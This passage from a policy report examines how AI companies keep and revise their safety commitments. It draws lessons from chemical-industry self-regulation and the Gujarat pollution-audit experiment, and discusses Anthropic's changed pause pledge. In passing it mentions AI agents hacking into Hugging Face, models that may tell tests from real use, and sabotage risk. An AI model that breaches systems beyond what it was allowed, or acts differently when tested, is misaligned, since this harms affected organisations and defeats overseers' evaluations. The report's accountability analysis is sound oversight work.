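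Several AI laws now penalise false statements, but it is harder to make detection more likely through legislation. If OpenAI did admit far more incidents to California's investigators than it had made public, that is roughly what the theory predicts, because prosecutors can demand records and punish false answers.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it.

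*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme with ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed actions but not results. One code required continuing reductions in waste, for instance, and a firm could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Every year each firm assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The report didn't need outside verification. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

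Developers' safety frameworks work much like Responsible Care, so it matters whether that program reduced pollution. King and Lenox compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using a government database to which American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, calculated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by the gap between its actual emissions and that figure.

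Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. By one statistical method, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a second method, which removes any permanent differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The second method uses only data from firms that joined or left after 1990, and there weren't many of those, since membership in the sample grew only from 130 to 160 by 1996. The evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement is therefore weak, but neither method produced any evidence that it sped them up.

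After Responsible Care began, its members improved at about the same rate as before, and the industry's faster improvement came from firms outside the programme. Someone who saw only the industry's totals could easily have concluded that the programme had made its members improve faster, because toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period and the industry as a whole improved faster once the programme began. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to non-members.

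The firms reported the emissions figures themselves. If members filled in the government's forms more carefully than other firms, they would have looked dirtier than they were. The study also left out worker accidents and other matters that the codes covered, so members may have improved in ways it didn't measure.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that American nuclear companies set up to improve safety. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, they competed less, and a government regulator could step in. The institute twice passed its assessments to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need punishments from "informed outsiders", meaning people independent of the industry who know enough to judge each firm.

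The chemical industry changed its programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's reply to the study, which was that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now had third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited his work with Lenox with directly helping the programme. He adds that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

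Responsible Care may have been worse than the average voluntary environmental programme. *Reality Check*, Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer's 2007 collection of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, concluded that such programmes can improve what firms do, but usually only modestly.

### Inspections, confessions and publicity

Pressure from a regulator seems to make self-regulation more reliable, but the kind of pressure matters. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their commitments to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of punishment.

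One explanation is that a plant that signs a commitment to avoid a particular penalty has what it wanted as soon as it signs. Another is that the plants that volunteered without a threat already had better managers. If the second is right, the finding is less useful to a regulator, because withdrawing a threat doesn't give a plant better managers.

Plants with poor compliance records, the ones a regulator most wants to improve, were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

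The same researchers had found a similar pattern when firms confess to violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) reported that a voluntary confession predicted later compliance for plants with clean records, but found no evidence that it did for plants with worse records. Companies tend to confess when they expect inspectors to find the violation anyway, so a regulator might mistake a well-timed confession for a change of attitude.

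Publicity can also reduce violations when the information comes from a reliable source. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (Evans, 2016) studied a list that the Environmental Protection Agency kept of plants with suspected serious violations. Putting plants on the list reduced their average probability of a violation by 10 to 15 percentage points, and releasing the list to the public reduced it by 15 to 23 points. The agency had inspections and official records, whereas a similar list of AI developers would have to rely largely on information the developers volunteered.

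### Who pays the pollution auditor?

Hiring an outside checker doesn't necessarily make a firm's claims more reliable. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve a plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report, but the plant still chose and paid its auditor.

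Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a package of changes:

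- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

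The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, to measure how honestly auditors reported under that system.

Auditors' reports under the old system were not very honest. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

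Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could collect the higher fee without reporting accurately if nobody checked their readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring them work if plants could choose their auditors.

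The checks probably deterred more lying than you would expect from the 20% figure. If an auditor invents one reading, there is a one-in-five chance that an engineer will remeasure it. If the auditor invents ten, and each independently has the same chance of being remeasured, the chance that at least one will be is about 89%.

Plants cut pollution in response to the more honest reports. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because they discharged less into water. But the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70%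 of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore keep polluting at the same level with little risk of such a threat, even if an auditor reported it honestly.

The trial didn't solve the problem of plants failing to report. In both groups, roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a typical year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them for it. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit. As in Dye's theory, a regulator couldn't assume the worst about a plant that filed no report, because some plants had closed or believed that the rule didn't apply to them.

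The new system didn't end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of the particle readings as just below the limit, while only 14% of the engineers' measurements fell there. The researchers put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but called these figures tentative. They warned that the engineers might start colluding with auditors if the system lasted longer than two years.

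### Which lessons apply to AI developers?

Much the same conflict of interest arises in AI, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, whatever it is measuring. Duflo and colleagues believed that this problem exists in every market for third-party audits, although their evidence comes from a single market.

Rechecking also works for some of AI developers' claims. An outsider with access to the company's records can check whether it ran a test, how many people worked on it and when managers saw the result. If the developer keeps the tested version of a model, an independent team can rerun a test with a fixed scoring rule on a random sample of questions. As with pollution readings, two competent people checking these claims should get about the same answer.

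But many of the claims that matter most can't be checked against a common legal limit. In Gujarat, the law limited every plant's boiler chimney to 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. No law sets a comparable limit on how much a model may help someone planning a biological attack, and developers choose their own thresholds. An outsider can confirm that a model scored 40% on a test without knowing whether 40% is dangerous.

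The result can also depend on the tester's skill. A competent engineer who measures the particles in a chimney will find them, but someone testing an AI model for a dangerous ability might miss it because they asked the wrong questions or gave the model poor tools. A second test that also finds nothing therefore supports the first only modestly.

Plants and AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could run their filters that day, which is one reason for unannounced visits. But an unannounced visit to the developer wouldn't help if the AI model can tell a test from real use.

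Severe accidents are so rare that a few years without one is weak evidence that a developer is safe. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 5% chance. The first has about a 95% chance of avoiding one for five years, and the second has about a 77% chance. An outsider who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be either type, and then sees five years without a catastrophe, should raise the probability that it is the safer type from 50% to only 55%.

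There are also far fewer AI developers and auditors. The Gujarat researchers could compare hundreds of plants and assign auditors from dozens of firms. A government would learn very little from a randomised trial with only a handful of leading developers. Few evaluators have the skills to examine an advanced model, so random assignment might send somebody who doesn't understand the system.

The regulator in Gujarat was also willing to use its powers. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants that later filed audits, so plant managers had reason to fear that an honest report could lead to a penalty. AI developers have seen few such penalties, and more accurate reports may change little if developers don't expect anyone to act on them.

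## Have AI companies done what they promised governments?

King and Lenox could compare the chemical industry's promises with a government database of emissions. Researchers have nothing like it for AI companies, so they mostly check the companies' promises against documents the companies publish themselves.

They have looked closely at the commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed in July of that year, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

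- test their models by attacking them and looking for dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), using both staff and outside experts
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
- publish what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them
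- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked these against evidence each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

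The average score was 52%, or 53% in an earlier version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The scores describe conduct that is now about two years old. The EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 had not taken effect then, so the study is best read as a record of a time when companies had little besides their reputations to lose by breaking these promises.

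### How a promise became a score

For example, the researchers drew three indicators from the wording of the promise to protect model weights: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to people who need the weights for their jobs.

Anthropic earned two points for publishing a policy that described security controls for the weights and an insider-risk programme. In the same policy, it discussed tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that it restricted access to the weights, so it got a zero for the third indicator. Its score for this commitment was two out of three, or 67%.

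That was a good result by the standards of the group. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security, and the average was 17%. (The paper is inconsistent about one of the eleven, the data-analysis company Palantir. The text gives it no points for weight security, but a detailed table gives it all three, which would raise the average to 23%. Those three points also explain most of the difference between the overall averages of 52% and 53%.)

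Companies earned some points easily. The half that made no models producing sound or images automatically received all four points for marking such content. Without those points, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 50%. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would presumably have told their customers anyway. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the commitments changed what a company did.

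### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken it, or may have kept it without telling anyone. Some promises were too vague for anyone to say what would fulfil them.

Adobe, for example, said it had red-teamed its image generator but didn't say which risks it had looked for, so it scored zero for internal red-teaming. It may well have kept its promise. All 16 companies scored zero on the promise to help citizens understand AI, but the problem there was the promise's wording. Anthropic had asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system, but the researchers decided this didn't improve the public's understanding of AI. That seems fair, but the White House never explained what would have been enough.

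Some promises may not have applied to some of the companies. Several did little model development, so they had few weights to protect. The July 2023 version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built one could argue that most of the commitments never applied to it.

Wang and colleagues knew that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. They scored silence as zero anyway, because the companies had made the promises publicly and had said they supported transparency. Using only what companies chose to publish also meant that each company controlled its own score.

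A company can keep a promise without publicizing it, and sometimes has good reason to. Describing in detail how it guards its model weights might help a thief, and it may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. The researchers accept this, but they point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible. That is a good argument for publishing more, but it doesn't show what the companies that disclosed nothing were doing.

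A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some commitments than for others. A company can protect its model weights in secret, but a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses only works if they know about it. Eight companies scored zero on such rewards. Those zeros are much closer to evidence of broken promises than zeros on protecting weights would be, unless the researchers missed something, which is possible because companies often remove documents or make them hard to find.

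The ones are uncertain too, because a company could earn a point with a rather weak effort. Meta got the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation. The detailed table has 256 ones and 224 zeros, which puts the rate of fulfilment at 53%. The true rate could be lower, or as high as 100% if the companies quietly did everything they scored zero for.

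OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but the indicator was yes-or-no and didn't measure how thorough the tests were. In 2024, a whistleblower alleged that the company had planned the launch party for its GPT-4o model before it knew whether the launch was safe. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* relays the allegation from the Washington Post, which reported that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests in a week.

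Transformer also interviewed Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For instance, Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward schemes that excluded "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He was highly critical of the companies, but his conclusion sounds kinder than Wang and colleagues' average of 52% because he was asking whether the companies' conduct satisfied the commitments' very loose wording, while they wanted public proof.

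According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of sharing information or letting outsiders report problems. Meta has claimed that it fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points for sharing only when a company went beyond what it had told the public. Both readings are defensible because the promise was not specific about the kind of sharing required.

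The researchers recommend that future commitments state exactly what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled them, and that companies publish progress reports, perhaps six months after signing. The White House Accord now has deadlines but still doesn't specify what evidence is required.

### Did the first companies to sign do better?

Wang and colleagues report that the seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 44.6%. The individual scores in the text average 69.0% for the first group but 42.9% for the second. The 44.6% comes from the detailed table, where Palantir has its three extra points. Either way, the gap is about 25 percentage points.

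Signing two months earlier probably didn't cause the early signatories' higher scores, since Inflection also signed in July and scored only 37%. The other six early signatories were the six members of the industry's Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for all the other companies. Forum membership itself earned points on two indicators about sharing information, but removing both would narrow the gap by only about three points.

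The six members also include most of the largest American developers, which have more staff to test models and write up the results. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signatories' existing business better. If they are right, the White House mostly got companies to promise what they were already doing, and had less success with those that would have needed to change.

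### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026, so the grades predate the attack on Hugging Face. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, including "existential safety", or how well a company is preparing to control future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

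Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The table compares the July scores with the December scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
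| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F |

These grades are expert opinions about how safely each company behaves, whereas Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had shown that they kept particular promises. A company that promised very little could keep its word and still get an F, while one that broke a promise could rank first if its other work was better than its rivals'. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development, but this was one of many considerations.

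Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions. Small changes in grades mean little, since OpenAI's fell from C+ to C when its score dropped by only 0.03, in an edition that had two new indicators and a new reviewer.

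The institute is also an advocacy organisation. Its press release for the December edition, Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025), appears on a page that also promotes its multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation and its statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Two of the index's 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire. xAI didn't, for the first time since the first edition, so it is hard to know how much of its fall reflects worse conduct rather than missing information.

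Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Their concerns don't make their grades wrong, and people who worry about a danger are often the ones who have studied it. But a panel that thought catastrophe unlikely would probably have given less weight to existential safety, the area in which companies did worst.

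Mistral, which came last, told Axios the index penalises companies that publish their model weights. It said its customers can add whatever controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, which a company can do whether or not it publishes its weights.

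OpenAI and Google answered the December edition in more general terms and gave outsiders nothing new to check. According to The Independent, OpenAI said that it works with independent experts on safeguards and tests its models rigorously, and Google referred to its safety framework.

The index and the White House study rank the four developers they both cover in nearly the same order, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta. Both depend heavily on what the companies publish, so they don't independently confirm each other. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

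### The promises made in Seoul

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. This promise is unusually easy to check, because anyone can look for the frameworks.

Seven of the nine companies in the index had signed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published a framework by June 2026, but Z.ai and Mistral had not and were more than a year late. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had never signed, so they broke no promise by not publishing one. The index doesn't cover the other nine signatories, which include Microsoft, Amazon and Samsung.

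It is harder to find out whether a company follows its framework than whether it has published one. The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", meaning most of the policies and safeguards they describe are in operation. For Anthropic's rating, it cites the company's own answer to the questionnaire. It describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs.

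A company with a modest framework can finish implementing it sooner. The reviewers gave OpenAI's framework a C+ and Meta's a C-, even though Meta was further along in implementing its framework. They also found that the frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds or don't make clear who has the authority to stop a release.

### Sharing information with governments

Developers have also promised to let government testers examine their models before release. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic received a point from Wang and colleagues for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body, access to their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed with their own agreements in May 2026.

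A signed agreement shows that a company promised to give government testers access to its models. To check whether it kept that promise, an outsider would need to know, for each major release, how long before launch the testers received the model and whether it was the version the company launched. If a company hands over an early version 30 days before release and then improves it substantially in the final week, it has given the government access, but the testers haven't examined the product that customers receive.

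These promises should be easier to verify than most, because the government knows what it received. It could publish the date of each handover without revealing anything about how the models work. But the Trump administration doesn't plan to publish even its framework for these handovers.

Companies also promised in 2023 to work towards telling governments and one another about emerging dangers. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, would share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 it said that its members had done so but, as the Future of Life Institute notes, it didn't say which companies had shared what. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the industry's own account.

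According to the index, OpenAI's answer to the institute's questionnaire showed that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. SB 53 already required it to report some of them regardless of its own policies, but OpenAI didn't publish a disclosure framework until after the attack on Hugging Face.

Bengio and colleagues faced the same limits in the *International AI Safety Report*. They could count the safety frameworks companies had published, but found no established way to validate the release decisions those frameworks are supposed to govern.

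## Do published safety commitments stay the same?

Developers revise their safety frameworks from time to time, so a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. An outsider who compares the company's conduct only with the current version won't notice that the company promised more in an earlier one.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much of this rewriting companies disclose to readers. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with any changelog or announcement explaining a revision. Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven and traced 710 commitments, including those that appeared only in the newer text.

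### How to count a silent change

For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and decided whether any difference was material. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses, or what the company does after a bad test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a paragraph isn't. Zhu also recorded whether each material change strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, moved it to another document, or added a new one.

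Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision and asked whether somebody who had read nothing else would know that this commitment had changed in this direction. Three real changes show the possible answers:

- **Announced:** Meta wrote in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- **Partly announced:** Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. It told readers only that it was "adjusting" the schedule, so they couldn't tell whether the discussions would become more or less frequent.
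- **Silent:** OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. In the next version it kept only a clause that lets it use outside evaluators at its discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number that the company partly announced and *S* the number it didn't announce at all, there are two versions of the silent revision rate:

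strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Companies published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The lenient rate, which counts only the unmentioned changes, is 30% (118/392). The strict rate, which also counts the partly announced changes, is 64% (252/392).

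The strict rate is more useful for checking whether a particular promise still stands, while the lenient rate suits readers who only need to know which parts of the framework to reread. Both rates also depend on how finely one divides the text, because a company may describe a whole section in a single line. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

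xAI made the other four revisions. It published no account of any of them, so neither rate includes them. They contained 88 material changes, and counting all of these as silent would raise the lenient rate to 43% and the strict rate to 71%.

The rates also leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every insertion and deletion marked. Zhu treated these as fully disclosed and checked one in detail. The redline marked all five material changes in that revision, but Anthropic's written explanations left two of them unannounced or only partly announced.

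### Which way did the commitments move?

Zhu counted 306 material changes across all twelve revisions, excluding new commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the company weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework. (The paper's main table adds up to 307, which doesn't change the percentage.) When a company made a commitment stronger in some respects and weaker in others, Zhu counted it as weakened. Without those mixed cases, the share is 70%.

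This doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. The companies also added 173 commitments, 57 of them in a single revision by Meta. Added and strengthened commitments together slightly outnumber the 230 that companies weakened, removed or moved. But these counts don't measure the frameworks' overall strength, because one promise not to release a dangerous model may matter more than a dozen new promises about paperwork.

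Companies were less likely to make clear that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakened commitments (130 of 187) were changed silently, compared with 52% of strengthened ones (28 of 54). On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies mentioned the affected part of the framework about equally often in both cases.

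The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account. However, four of the eight contained at most four strengthened commitments each, so judging a few commitments differently could have changed the result for any of those four.

### How reliable is the study?

Zhu worked alone, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude models, which are made by one of the companies in the study, helped with the initial coding and carried out all the reliability checks. No other person coded the changes independently.

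The Claude models mostly agreed about which changes were material, but they disagreed much more about whether a company had announced a change. On a sample of fifty commitments, their agreement with Zhu about announcements was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced.

When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how vague a mention can be and still count. The strict rate is less sensitive to this, but eight revisions are too few to show whether companies that publish an itemised changelog disclose more than those that publish ordinary prose.

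The study also can't show why companies left changes out, and Zhu draws no conclusion about their motives. People who write a changelog may describe the large changes they intended and overlook smaller ones that colleagues made elsewhere in the document. Zhu points out that this would explain patchy accounts, but not why weakened promises were harder to spot. An organisation that wants to look careful would have a reason to describe those promises less clearly, but so would employees who were just more enthusiastic about their new ideas.

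Zhu also did not measure what companies did. A company can weaken a sentence about testing without changing how it tests, or keep the sentence and stop testing.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The most controversial revision was Anthropic's, in February 2026. The company's original framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pause the training of more powerful models, delay their deployment, or both, whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up.

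Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained a more complicated promise. If a model needed a stricter level of protection called ASL-3 and Anthropic couldn't provide it, the company would first try temporary measures. If those weren't enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one or delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were in place.

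Anthropic had put the ASL-3 protections in place in May 2025 and had never fully defined the levels above ASL-3. Its explicit promise to pause training therefore covered a standard it had already met. For more dangerous models, it had made only a general commitment not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

In a footnote, Anthropic also said it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the total risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy had a much narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe.

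*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits Anthropic to delaying a model in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
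- **Its rivals are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

About five weeks later, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That was presumably true all along, and the statement gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to.

The new policy matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker protections and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. AI companies know little about one another's unreleased models, and the policy contains no promise to wait if Anthropic can't tell whether a rival has contained the risks of a powerful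 new model.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and a single company might be unable to provide some of the protections that more powerful models would need. The company also argued in the policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

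In place of the old promises, Anthropic committed to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It also began publishing a list of safety goals, which it described as public targets rather than hard commitments. Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, disliked the revision at first but became more positive. They thought these documents partly made up for the loss of the promise to pause, and that it was better to admit a promise was unrealistic than to leave it in the policy and not follow it. They also noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any protection already in place.

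Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to any developer's safety promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A LessWrong commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

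Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic didn't correct that impression. The complaint is fair even though the escape clause was public, because the company benefited from looking more committed than it was.

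The timing also raises a question about why Anthropic changed the policy. On 10 February, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had made the risks from a model with harmful goals of its own acceptably low. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

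This doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 anyway, and it had trouble measuring the threshold, which is a decent reason to change it. However, Anthropic didn't mention the change when it announced the new policy.

### What Anthropic told its readers

Zhu found 86 material changes in version 3.0. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention the other 27. The unannounced share is therefore 31%, or 67% if partly announced changes are included. Of the 60 changes to existing commitments, 56 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

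Zhu was generous in counting the removal of the pause commitment as announced. Anthropic's announcement referred to "more realistic unilateral commitments" but never used the word "pause". Karnofsky called the move away from pausing the biggest change in the new version, but he wrote this in a personal post, which Zhu's rules exclude because it wasn't a company statement.

One of the silent changes removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The only ability on the list was cyber operations, and five months after the change, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face.

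In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to record any differences between versions in a changelog, and it repeated the promise in version 3.0. But it wrote only two sentences in the changelog for version 3.0, calling the update a comprehensive rewrite and referring readers to the announcement. It has since done better, publishing a redline for each of the four revisions from April to July 2026. One of those revisions also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees Anthropic, the power to request an external review of the company's risk reports.

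### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The AI Safety Index's reviewers accused all four leading American developers of "moving the goalposts" on their pause pledges, according to Axios. The passages Zhu quotes from the other three companies' frameworks show that the companies loosened different things.

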